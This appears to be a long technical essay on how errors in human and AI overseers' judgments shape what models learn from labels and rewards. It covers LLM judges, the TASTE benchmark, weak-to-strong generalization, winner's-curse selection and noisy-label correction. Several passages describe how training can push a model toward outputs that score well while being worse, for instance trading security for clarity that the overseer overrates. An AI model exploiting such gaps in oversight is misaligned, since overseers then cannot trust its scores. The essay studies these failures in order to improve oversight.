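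Too much movement suggests that the judge over-reacts to new evidence or neglects what they knew before, while too little suggests under-reaction or confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for an existing view. The test misses some predictable revisions. For one step, movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁), which is zero whenever pₜ = 0.5. A rater who always starts at 0.5 and always drifts up to 0.75 would therefore pass, although their average revision would show the upward drift.

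The test also doesn't work on scores alone. A change from 2 to 9 on a ten-point scale may be reasonable or absurd, depending on how unsure the rater was when they gave the 2. For scores, expected movement equals the expected fall in variance, so the rater has to report a range as well as a number.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved unusually far on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, which suggests that a developer could identify raters who revise too much and give their judgments less weight. An algorithm's predictions of baseball games moved slightly too little. On Betfair, a large betting exchange, prices moved about as much as uncertainty fell, after Augenblick and Rabin removed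 rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

Nordhaus's forecasters revised too slowly and these too quickly, perhaps partly because the evidence differed in strength. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If raters of AI work share this tendency, a confident tone may sway them too much and a failed test too little. Averaging all their revisions could then hide both errors.

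### Language models as judges

The clearest comparison between people and a language model comes from an experiment in forecasting a series of numbers. Each value is the previous one multiplied by a persistence ρ, plus a random shock. At ρ = 0, past values don't help predict the next one, and at ρ = 1, the latest value is the best forecast. Afrouzi and colleagues showed about 207 people 40 values and asked them to forecast the next two, then repeated this for 40 rounds. Each value therefore had an early and a late forecast, which the regression of error on revision requires. People over-reacted at every level of persistence, most of all at ρ = 0.

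Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, 2026) gave the task to Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and found the same pattern. They also tried two changes to the instructions, then trained the model on about 30,000 examples, each paired with the correct forecast.

| Version of the model | Slope at ρ = 0 | Slope at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.456 | −0.260 |
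| Told that it is a rational investor | −0.472 | −0.255 |
| Warned against extrapolating trends | −0.438 | −0.150 |
| Trained on correct forecasts | −0.073 | −0.027 |

Only the training brought the slopes close enough to zero to be statistically indistinguishable from it.

These slopes show the direction of the mistake better than its size. At ρ = 0 the right forecast never changes, so every revision is an error. If the early and late forecasts have equal variance, the slope is then −0.5 whether the revisions are small or large. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) avoids this problem by regressing each forecast on the latest value, which gives the persistence implied by a model's forecasts. For GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, the implied persistence was close to the true value in short-term forecasts, but their longer-term forecasts had human-like biases.

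Judging an argument is closer to an overseer's work than extending a series is. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) examined how six models' stated beliefs changed as they reasoned about three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contested opinions from an internet forum, and whether a conference would accept a paper. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the probability expressed at each stage. The researchers then regressed the change in belief on the belief before it and called the slope the Martingale Score. This is the regression of r on p, with each later belief used in place of the truth.

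When a model reasoned alone, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a slope of 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 gains 0.05 more at the next step than one that starts at 0.3. Asking the models to think critically made little difference overall. The results were less clear when two copies of a model debated each other. In debates about forecasts, none of the 18 slopes differed reliably from zero.

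He and colleagues call this entrenchment because the models moved further towards the side they already favoured. A positive slope could also arise if models open cautiously and commit themselves later, which would be harmless if the later belief were the better one. Their forecasting results count against this explanation. Answering 50% every time gives an average squared error of 0.25. Combinations with slopes near zero had slightly lower error than this, while those with slopes around 0.04 had higher error. He and colleagues did not establish a link between slope and error for paper decisions, perhaps because the decisions themselves are noisy.

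Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite fault in five leading models, which over-reacted to new results. The models chose which experiments to run in tasks such as protein design, saw the results, and chose again. The over-reaction appeared in every dataset where Akke and colleagues could measure beliefs, and was strongest after the first batch. The findings may differ because models in the Martingale Score study mainly reasoned further from what they already had, while those choosing experiments received a few new results each time. An AI judge may therefore harden its first impression when told to think longer, and change its view too much when given a new piece of evidence.

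Akke and colleagues also corrected a flaw in both tests. A researcher cannot observe a model's belief directly, and any random error in reading it looks like over-reaction, because a reading that is too high by accident will probably be lower next time. If the error has variance σ² and the true belief b has variance Var(b), even a perfectly rational judge will appear to have a slope of

−σ² / (Var(b) + σ²)

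The error also adds 2σ² to the apparent movement at each step. Their remedy for the slope is to use the belief from one step earlier, whose reading error does not enter the change under study:

slope = Cov(bₜ₊₁ − bₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁)

On a simulated rational judge, the usual formula gave a slope of −0.035 and the corrected formula gave 0.002. Reading errors of this kind push the slope down, so they probably don't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

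The expression for the false slope is the same, apart from its symbols, as the one for the share of noise in GDP announcements. Whether to make the correction depends on the purpose. If the number a judge reports is the reward, its random part reaches the model in training, so the uncorrected slope is the relevant one. Augenblick and Rabin similarly would rather detect very large random errors than remove them.

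*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) instead compares a model's updates with those of a human crowd, on the grounds that shifts in a crowd's forecast reliably reflect rational revision. The results on consensus forecasts give reason to doubt this, since a consensus can be slow to move and a model that matched it perfectly would be just as slow.

### Second looks at AI work

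In all these tests, the same judge gives both the earlier and the later judgment. Developers more often have one judgment from each of two judges, which measures disagreement between people rather than revision. Two reviewers can disagree even if neither ever changes a score, and both may later revise a score they agreed on. If a second person supplies the later judgment, r includes the difference between the two people's standards.

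*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) contains both kinds of evidence. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals for AI safety research written by an AI model, with four researchers to each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each preference between two proposals against the preferences of the researchers in the other pair.

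| Stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Chance agreement would be 50%. Overall, discussion did not increase the researchers' agreement with their colleagues. Agreement rose only among judgments they felt strongly about, and that nine-point rise could easily be luck, since there were only 76 such judgments before discussion and 65 after. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57% agreement, so if the gain is real, it came from the conversation and not from pooling two opinions.

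For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held preferences from after the discussion, and only where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs of proposals, and they estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the labels. For this estimate, they drew each proposal's score at random from the two researchers in the other pair, so different people may have scored the two proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

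How often two judges agree can differ from how often each is right. If each is right with probability q and their errors are unrelated, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77% would then mean that each is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. Shared errors would raise agreement without making either judge more accurate. The labels are also fairly quick judgments. Judges were scheduled to spend about six minutes alone with each proposal and four minutes discussing it, and a commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

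Recordings of the discussions show which disagreements a second look could settle. In 17% of 129 cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both had found the text confusing. Another 9% arose because someone did not know of earlier work. More careful reading or a literature search would remove much of the disagreement in these cases. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and only results could resolve these. In a further 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, which no evidence about the proposal would settle. One pair disagreed over whether a simple first step was worth more than a newer idea, and their rankings were essentially unchanged after they discussed it.

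Ratings by AI judges are easy to repeat under the same conditions, because a model can answer again with no memory of its first answer. When Baig and colleagues gave the same model the same comparison twice, its stated probability shifted by between 3 and 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted it by up to 25 points. These shifts are all noise, because the proposals had not changed. Half the variance of the differences between repeated ratings estimates the noise variance of a single rating. Averaging several ratings reduces this noise.

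Asking a judge the same question again cannot expose a mistake it makes every time. Claude Opus 5 shifted by only about 5 points when asked again, but its choices matched the researchers' labels little better than chance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them. One consistent mistake was favouring proposals that answered the question they were written for, although the instructions said not to focus on this. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

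Labels can also change without anyone changing their mind. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* describes GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 internet comments that people tagged with emotions. Five people read "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and gave five different answers. Approval became the only official label because two of the answers included it, and the dataset kept only emotions that at least two people had chosen. A sixth reader who chose gratitude would have added a second label, even if the first five hadn't changed their minds.

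Kucharski's other example is an audit of CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents. Claude Opus 4.5's score had to go up after its answers exposed errors in the automatic grading. The direction of that revision was predictable from how the audit began, because people who recheck only a model's failures can find answers the grader wrongly rejected but not ones it wrongly accepted.

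## What a model learns from each kind of provisional label

A model trained on provisional judgments can't reproduce every one of them, because outputs that look the same to the model may have received different scores. It learns their average instead. Let x be everything the model can see about an output, and f(x) its prediction of the score. Many training methods minimise the average squared error, and for any given x that error splits in two:

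E[(p − f(x))² | x] = Var(p | x) + (E[p | x] − f(x))²

The model cannot change the first term, so its best prediction is f(x) = E[p | x]. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for yes-or-no labels, the best prediction is likewise the share of "yes" labels among cases that look alike.

The developer wants the model to learn E[y | x], the average true value of y given x. This equals the average provisional label given x only if the revisions average zero at every x.

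Noise can easily meet this condition. If p = y + e and the error e averages zero at every x, then E[p | x] = E[y | x], however large the errors are. A careless overseer's errors then mean that the developer needs more labels, but the model still learns E[y | x]. With news, p = E[y | I] is the overseer's best guess from information I. If I includes everything in x, the guesses are right on average within every group of cases that the model can tell apart, and the model again learns E[y | x]. If x contains information that the overseer lacks, the guesses can't fully reflect it, and the model usually learns to give it too little weight.

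The textbook rule for regression is that random error in an explanatory variable shrinks its estimated effect towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation, while random error in the outcome causes no bias. In *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, the economists Hyslop and Imbens (2001) showed that the rule reverses when the recorded values are best guesses. Error in an explanatory variable then causes no bias, and error in the outcome shrinks the estimated effects. A training label plays the part of the outcome, so a careful guess introduces bias where random error would not. Hyslop and Imbens were writing about surveys, and in the working paper (2000) they suggest that people who know they are unsure of a value may report their best estimate of it, as a conscientious rater might.

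### A more accurate label and a worse student

Suppose the quality of a computer program is y = a + b, where a is how clearly the program is written and b is how secure it is. The two are unrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. The model being trained has access to both. The overseer sees a exactly but has only an impression of b, s = b + n, where n is an unrelated error with variance 1.

One overseer reports the impression unadjusted and scores the program a + s. Another adjusts for the error that makes up half the variance in s. This overseer's best guess of b is s/2, so the score is a + s/2.

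| Label | Error in the label | Its variance | What the student learns | Variance of the student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw impression, a + s | n | 1 | a + b | 0 |
| Best guess, a + s/2 | (n − b)/2 | 0.5 | a + b/2 | 0.25 |

The second overseer's best guess is twice as accurate by this measure, but the student trained on it is worse. In both cases n averages out over many programs, but the second overseer has halved b as well as n, and more labels won't restore the missing half of b. The second overseer would also pass economists' tests of efficiency, while the first would fail because regressing revisions on scores gives a slope of −1/3. A developer who chose overseers by accuracy or efficiency would therefore choose the wrong one here.

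Giving security half its proper weight can change which program the student prefers. A program with a = 1 and b = 0 is worth 1, and one with a = 0 and b = 1.5 is worth 1.5, but the student trained on best guesses scores them 1 and 0.75. The harder security is to judge, the more the student underweights it. If the variance of n is 4, the best guess of b is s/5, and the student gives security a fifth of its proper weight. An overseer who can't judge security at all will guess a, and the student will learn that security makes no difference.

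A model can also learn to undervalue one quality while overvaluing another, and Hyslop and Imbens find in their working paper that estimated effects can be too large as well as too small. If we change the example so that clear programs tend to be secure, with a correlation of 0.5 between a and b, and the overseer sees only a, then the best guess of b is a/2 and the score is 1.5a. The student can see when a clear program is insecure, but it learns to value clarity at 1.5 times its worth and security at nothing. Similarly, an overseer who sensibly treats polish as a sign of correctness could train a model to value polish for its own sake.

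A model needs more labels when it learns from raw impressions. When a model fits k normally distributed inputs to N labels by ordinary least squares, random scatter of variance σ² in the labels adds σ²k/(N − k − 1) to its average squared error. The scatter has variance 1 for the raw label and 0.25 for the best guess, but the best guess also adds the permanent error of 0.25. Models trained on the two labels have equal error at N = 4k + 1. With two inputs, the raw label is better from the tenth example on. With 1,000 inputs, most of them irrelevant, the raw label becomes better after about 4,000 examples.

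So far we have assumed that the student can't predict n. If it can, the ranking of the two labels reverses. Suppose the overseer assumes long programs are secure, so that n depends on length, which the student can see. The student trained on raw impressions then learns a + b + n, with an error variance of 1, and the one trained on best guesses learns a + b/2 + n/2, with an error variance of 0.5. An error unrelated to the truth counts as noise by the economists' definition, but a student may still be able to learn it perfectly.

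*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives a medical example. A model is meant to predict who has diabetes, but the data record only who has been diagnosed. If one group has more undiagnosed cases, the model will learn to underestimate that group's risk, and people in the group may miss further tests.

If an AI judge always gives the same score to the same output, all its errors depend on the output, so a model trained on its scores can learn all of them if it sees enough of the output and has enough examples. Noise is safest when it comes from something the model can't observe, such as which of several raters happened to pick up the task.

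### Strong models with weak supervisors

Researchers have studied this gap in knowledge directly by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels. If the strong model outperforms its supervisor, they call the result weak-to-strong generalization. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) as an analogy for people supervising AI more capable than they are.

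Burns et al. (2023) trained a small model (the supervisor) on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, then measured how much of the performance gap between the supervisor and this copy the student recovered. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

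Students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students did worst at reward modelling on comparisons of ChatGPT replies, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. This task most resembles learning from an overseer's judgment, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback would probably work poorly for models far beyond human ability.

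A weak model that gives well-calibrated probabilities is making best guesses, so the worked example suggests that its student's predictions will be attenuated. This need not lower the student's accuracy, because if a 90% chance of "yes" shrinks to 70%, the answer is still yes. The answer changes only when the shrinkage is uneven, as with a + b/2, and the considerations point in different directions. Burns and colleagues did not separate uniform from uneven shrinkage, but one of their remedies would counteract the uniform kind. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answer, even when that answer contradicted the supervisor's label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or did harm, when supervisor and student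 were close in ability.

The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. In reward modelling, students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the data once. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may make the method look better than it is, because a future model, having read a great deal of human writing, may find human errors easier to imitate than their students found the errors of a small model.

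### Errors that pass through the student

Why should a student trained to imitate its supervisor outperform it at all? Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave an answer for squared error. They call the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels the misfit, and proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

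The proof is a form of Pythagoras's theorem. If all the functions the student could learn are pictured as a flat surface, the truth lies on that surface and the supervisor's labels lie above it. Training finds the point on the surface directly below the labels. The distance from the labels to that point is the misfit, and the student is closer to the truth than the labels are because training removes the vertical part of the error. In the worked example, the best guess has an error of 0.5 and the student misses the labels by n/2, a misfit of 0.25, which leaves the student with an error of 0.25. The raw impression has an error of 1 and a misfit of 1, which leaves the student with an error of 0.

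The theorem requires that the student can represent the truth and that its possible functions form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. The set is convex when training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network. In experiments with artificial data and with predictions of molecular properties, the gain was close to the misfit. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, giving the supervisor the better representation of the data, the misfit instead measured how much accuracy the student lost. A student's disagreement with its supervisor is therefore a good sign only if the student has the better representation.

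Later work relaxed the conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to cross-entropy, which makes it apply to classification. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, removed the need for convexity by averaging over the randomness in both models' training. They found that a gain is more likely when the student is close to the average of the supervisors that could have produced it, because averaging cancels out the quirks of individual supervisors.

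Too many labels from one supervisor can undo this. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) studied a supervisor and a student with identical abilities and training. The student outperformed the supervisor only when the number of labels was moderate. With too few it learned too little, and with too many it also learned the supervisor's noise. That noise came from the supervisor's own training data, so it was the same in every label for a given input. In the worked example, by contrast, more labels always help because the overseer makes a fresh error on each program.

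What matters in all these cases is the part of the overseer's error that the student can learn. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, made this exact. For a student that fits the labels by least squares,

student's error = A + (average square of the learnable part of the overseer's error)

where A is the error that would remain even with perfect labels. They describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest errors lie within what the student can represent.

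The formula also shows how weighting supervisors by accuracy can produce a less accurate student. In the worked example, a developer could blend the two labels into a + cs, with c between 1/2 and 1. The label's error variance, (1 − c)² + c², is lowest at c = 1/2, but the student's, (1 − c)², is lowest at c = 1. Li and Cai prove that, once A is subtracted from both errors, a student trained on the most accurate blend can have a larger error than one trained on the best blend, by any factor.

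A developer also cannot find the best blend by studying the labels alone. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that would produce the same labels from two supervisors. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels reduces the error by 3 under one truth and increases it by 1 under the other. A small audit may be enough to choose the weights, because the number of audited labels needed depends on the number of supervisors and how noisy the audited labels are, not on how many features the student has.

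These results apply to squared error and to students that are linear in the labels, meaning that training on a blend of two sets of labels gives the same blend of the two students. Full training of a language model is not linear in this sense. All of Li and Cai's experiments used artificial data. In one simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai leave open how often real supervisors make structured errors like these.

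Recent experiments with language models have been more encouraging than those of 2023. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a weak model's internal activations whether each of its answers was right, and kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. On multiple-choice questions, training on the labels kept from a supervisor with 52.6% accuracy raised a much larger student's accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1%. Correct labels raised it to 87.0%, and even randomly chosen labels from the same supervisor raised it to 86.0%. The network worked on new questions of the same type but did worse when the type of task changed. Because it learned from questions with known answers, developers could not train one this way for judgments that nobody can check.

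### Choosing outputs by their score

Developers use scores to train models and also to choose outputs. A system may write several answers and show the user only the one that scores highest. For this purpose the best guess is the better label. Suppose the system in the worked example writes four programs, with a, b and n all normally distributed, and picks the one the overseer scores highest.

| Score used to choose | Average score of the chosen program | Average quality of the chosen program |
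|---|---|---|
| Raw impression, a + s | 1.78 | 1.19 |
| Best guess, a + s/2 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Choosing programs by the best guess gives slightly better programs than choosing by the raw impression, and an accurate estimate of how good they are. The raw impression overstates their quality by half. In training, n averages out over many programs, but here the system picks a single program, partly because its n happened to be high.

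The damage is greater when some outputs are harder to judge than others. Let true quality have mean zero and variance 1, and let the overseer's error have a standard deviation of 0.5 for easy cases and 2 for hard ones. The expected quality of an output is its score times the share of the score's variance that is real:

E[y | p] = p / (1 + σ²)

A score of 3 therefore implies an expected quality of 3/1.25 = 2.4 for an easy case and 3/5 = 0.6 for a hard one. Yet hard cases score at least 3 about 25 times as often as easy ones (about 9.0% against 0.36%). If a developer starts with equal numbers of each and keeps everything that scores at least 3, about 96% of the kept cases will be hard. The kept cases will have an average score of about 4.0 and an average quality of about 0.9. Ranking by expected quality instead favours easy cases, because 13% of them have an expected quality above 1, compared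 with 1.3% of hard ones.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the general problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest of several tends to be too high, because people are more likely to choose an option they have overestimated. With three options that are all worth zero, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option will disappoint by 0.85 on average. The problem shrinks when one option really is better. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one point apart and 0.21 when they are two points apart, up from the 0.22 and 0.05 they first reported.

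They propose ranking options by posterior means. The decision-maker states in advance how true values are likely to be distributed, states how reliable each estimate is, and combines the two using Bayes' rule. For normally distributed values, this gives the shrinkage formula above. It works because a posterior mean is already the average true value given all the estimates. The choice depends only on those estimates, so it adds no information about the error, and the average disappointment is zero whichever option is chosen.

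The calculation is only as accurate as its assumptions about how true values are distributed and how reliable the estimates are. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay about choosing between charities, argues that Bayesian remedies are often unrealistic because people can't put precise probabilities on uncertainty they poorly understand. The objection is strongest for the outputs that most need the correction, because a developer who can't judge an output often won't know how unreliable its estimated value is.

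Shrinkage has a better record when reliability can be estimated from repeated measurements. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd (2026) reports that a version of it reduced the bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta, even when the data departed substantially from its assumptions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the same bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. In the main study, the final score on those questions exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

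Hu and Tang could estimate from the scores how much of a winner's advantage was real. In one check with 16 questions, the winners' measured advantage was 5.0 points too high on average, and shrinking it brought the average to within 0.6 points of the true value. But when they used a shrinkage rule to decide which rewrites to keep, the finished instructions were no better than those from keeping the highest scorer. This may be because the loops used the same questions in every round. A version that won partly by luck kept its inflated score, and later rewrites had to beat that score, so keeping the highest scorer may have been a stricter rule than it seemed.

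A larger search doesn't remove the effect of noise either. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) considers a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus exponentially distributed noise. If a share q of the answers is correct and the noise averages β, it follows that the highest scorer among an unlimited number of answers is correct with probability

qe^(1/β) / (qe^(1/β) + 1 − q)

For q = 30%, this is 98% when β is 0.2, 54% when β is 1, and 34% when β is 5. In the last case, unlimited search is barely better than picking an answer at random.

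### When training changes the outputs

The average gain from choosing the best candidate in a fixed pool is limited. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the best of N normally distributed values is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.0 for 100 candidates and 4.3 for 10,000. Training doesn't have this limit because it changes the pool, and the shrinkage formula holds only for the pool it came from.

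The overseer who scores programs at a + s/2 is right to halve s, the impression of security, as long as actual security, b, averages zero. Suppose the student finds a way of writing programs that raises a by 1 and lowers b by 1.5. The programs are now worth 0.5 less on average. The overseer's impression of their security falls by 1.5, as it should, but the score counts only half of that drop. The score therefore rises by 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and training rewards the change. A reward model that had learned a + b/2 would make the same mistake. The overseer hasn't become careless and the student hasn't deceived anyone, but the scores, which used to be right on average, are now 0.75 too high because the overseer still assumes the old average level of security.

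The raw impression would have fallen by 0.5, as much as the quality did. The impression contains no assumption about how secure a typical program is, so it can't go out of date in this way. It would fail if the student learned to raise n itself, which is the separate problem of influencing the overseer.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large, with the estimated gain far above the real one, even when all the common defences of a predictive model hold. Those defences are that the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data came from a randomised trial, the type of model is flexible enough to capture the truth, and separate data were used to choose the decisions and to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues also examined 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains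 from data-driven decisions. All but two had estimated the gains with a predictive model of what would have happened under other decisions.

The cause is again shrinkage. Flexible models pull their predictions towards zero where data are scarce, to avoid fitting chance patterns. The resulting errors are small across the historical cases, so the model looks accurate and calibrated, but a new way of making decisions can concentrate on the cases where the errors are large. Training a second model on separate data doesn't help, because a model trained in the same way will make the same errors. To show the size of the effect, Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities when no assignment could achieve higher employment than random assignment. The standard method estimated a gain of about 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%.

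They accept that existing corrections can work when a decision-maker is comparing a few options that would each apply to everyone, because a simple average measures each option without bias. A developer using fresh ratings to choose between two finished chatbots is in that position. Training a chatbot is more like assigning refugees, because the system makes a separate choice for every prompt and a reward model predicts how good each choice is.

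This suggests applying shrinkage as late as possible. Raters would report what they saw and, separately, how sure they were. The reward model would learn from the unshrunk impressions. If it learned E[y | x] correctly, its scores would be best guesses based on all the information available to it, not only what the overseer could see. Developers would then make any remaining correction for the reward model's own errors when using its scores to choose outputs. They would have to re-estimate that correction from newly audited outputs whenever training had changed what the AI writes.

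## Correcting for errors in labels and rewards

Many provisional judgments are yes-or-no labels, such as whether code is secure or an answer is right. Random mistakes in these labels distort what a model learns, no matter how many labels there are. But a developer who knows how often the overseer wrongly says yes and wrongly says no can use simple arithmetic to remove the distortion on average.

### The correction for yes-or-no labels

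The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that the overseer approves a right answer, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that the overseer approves a wrong one. Suppose the rates are 0.8 and 0.3. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, cites a language model with similar rates, which approved 84% of right answers to a set of competition mathematics problems and 34% of wrong ones.

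The noise transition matrix lists the chance of each label for each true value:

| | Overseer approves (p = 1) | Overseer rejects (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (y = 1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Wrong answer (y = 0) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The first column gives the average label for each kind of answer, which one formula can express:

E[p | y] = FPR + (TPR − FPR)y

Solving for y gives the correction:

corrected label = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

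If the overseer approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4 for an approval and (0 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.6 for a rejection. Right answers then average 0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0, as they should. If the overseer approves 45% of a chatbot's answers, then (0.45 − 0.3)/0.5 = 30% of them are right.

The method goes back to *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013), which corrects the training loss rather than the label. For each example, it takes a weighted loss for the given label and subtracts a weighted loss for the opposite label. The weights here are 1.4 and 0.4 for an approved answer, and 1.6 and 0.6 for a rejected one. The corrected loss, averaged over the overseer's mistakes, equals the loss on the true label. The simpler formula above is the special case in which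 the "loss" is just the label.

The correction increases variance. Dividing by 0.5 multiplies the variance of the labels by four, so if half the answers are right, the developer needs about four times as many labels to estimate that share as precisely as with perfect ones. If the overseer approved right answers at a rate of 0.55 and wrong answers at 0.45, the developer would need 100 times as many. If the two rates are equal, the overseer's approval carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

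A developer who only wants yes-or-no predictions can use a simpler fix, which is to change the model's cut-off. If the overseer approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an answer with probability q of being right is approved with probability 0.3 + 0.5q. A model that learns these approval probabilities and says "right" above 50% will do so whenever q exceeds 40%. Raising the cut-off to 55% makes it say "right" only when q exceeds 50%. Natarajan and colleagues prove that giving different weights to mistakes on approved and rejected examples has the same effect. The weighting is set by a single number, which a developer can tune without knowing either error rate. On artificial data with 40% of the labels wrong, their methods classified more than 88% of cases correctly. If the overseer wrongly approves and wrongly rejects at the same rate, and that rate is below 50%, the cut-off can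 stay at 50%.

### Errors that follow the question

The error in a yes-or-no label depends on the truth, so it is never pure noise in the economists' sense. The matrix shows how strong the dependence is:

Cov(p − y, y) = −(1 − TPR + FPR) Var(y)

If the overseer makes any mistakes, the labels understate every difference. Two kinds of answer that are right 90% and 50% of the time are approved 75% and 55% of the time, so a gap of 40 points becomes 20. Unlike an overseer's missing information, these mistakes shrink all differences by the same factor. The ranking therefore stays the same, and dividing by TPR − FPR (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) restores the original gaps.

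All of this assumes the two rates are the same for every question. But an ill-informed overseer errs on the questions where the missing information matters. Suppose an overseer believes a popular misconception that affects one question in five, and the share of answers that are right is the same for those questions as for the rest.

| Questions | Approves right answers | Approves wrong answers | Corrected label, right | Corrected label, wrong |
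|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80%) | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Misconception (20%) | 0.20 | 0.90 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The overall rates are again 0.8 and 0.3, and the corrected labels are right on average. But on the questions with the misconception, the corrected label favours the wrong answer by 1.4 points. An audit that recorded only the overall rates would miss this. Using a separate matrix for those questions would solve the problem, but the developer would first have to identify them.

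Real checkers err unevenly. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a checker rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Error rates can also change during training. The same checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but 17% of those from a strong one. If it approved 80% of right answers from both models, TPR − FPR would be 0.48 for the weak model and −0.03 for the strong one.

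*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) models the overseer instead of assuming a fixed error rate. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry formula for how likely a particular annotator's choice is to match that person's real preferences. In a test with unreliable annotators, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models produced by existing methods. The adjustment depends on a good estimate of what each annotator knows.

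### The threshold in reinforcement learning

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training with verifiable rewards, has the model write several answers to the same question. It then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

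Standardising the rewards cancels this correction if it was made beforehand, because subtracting the false positive rate from every reward and dividing by a positive constant doesn't change the standardised values. Developers therefore have to apply the correction after standardising, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

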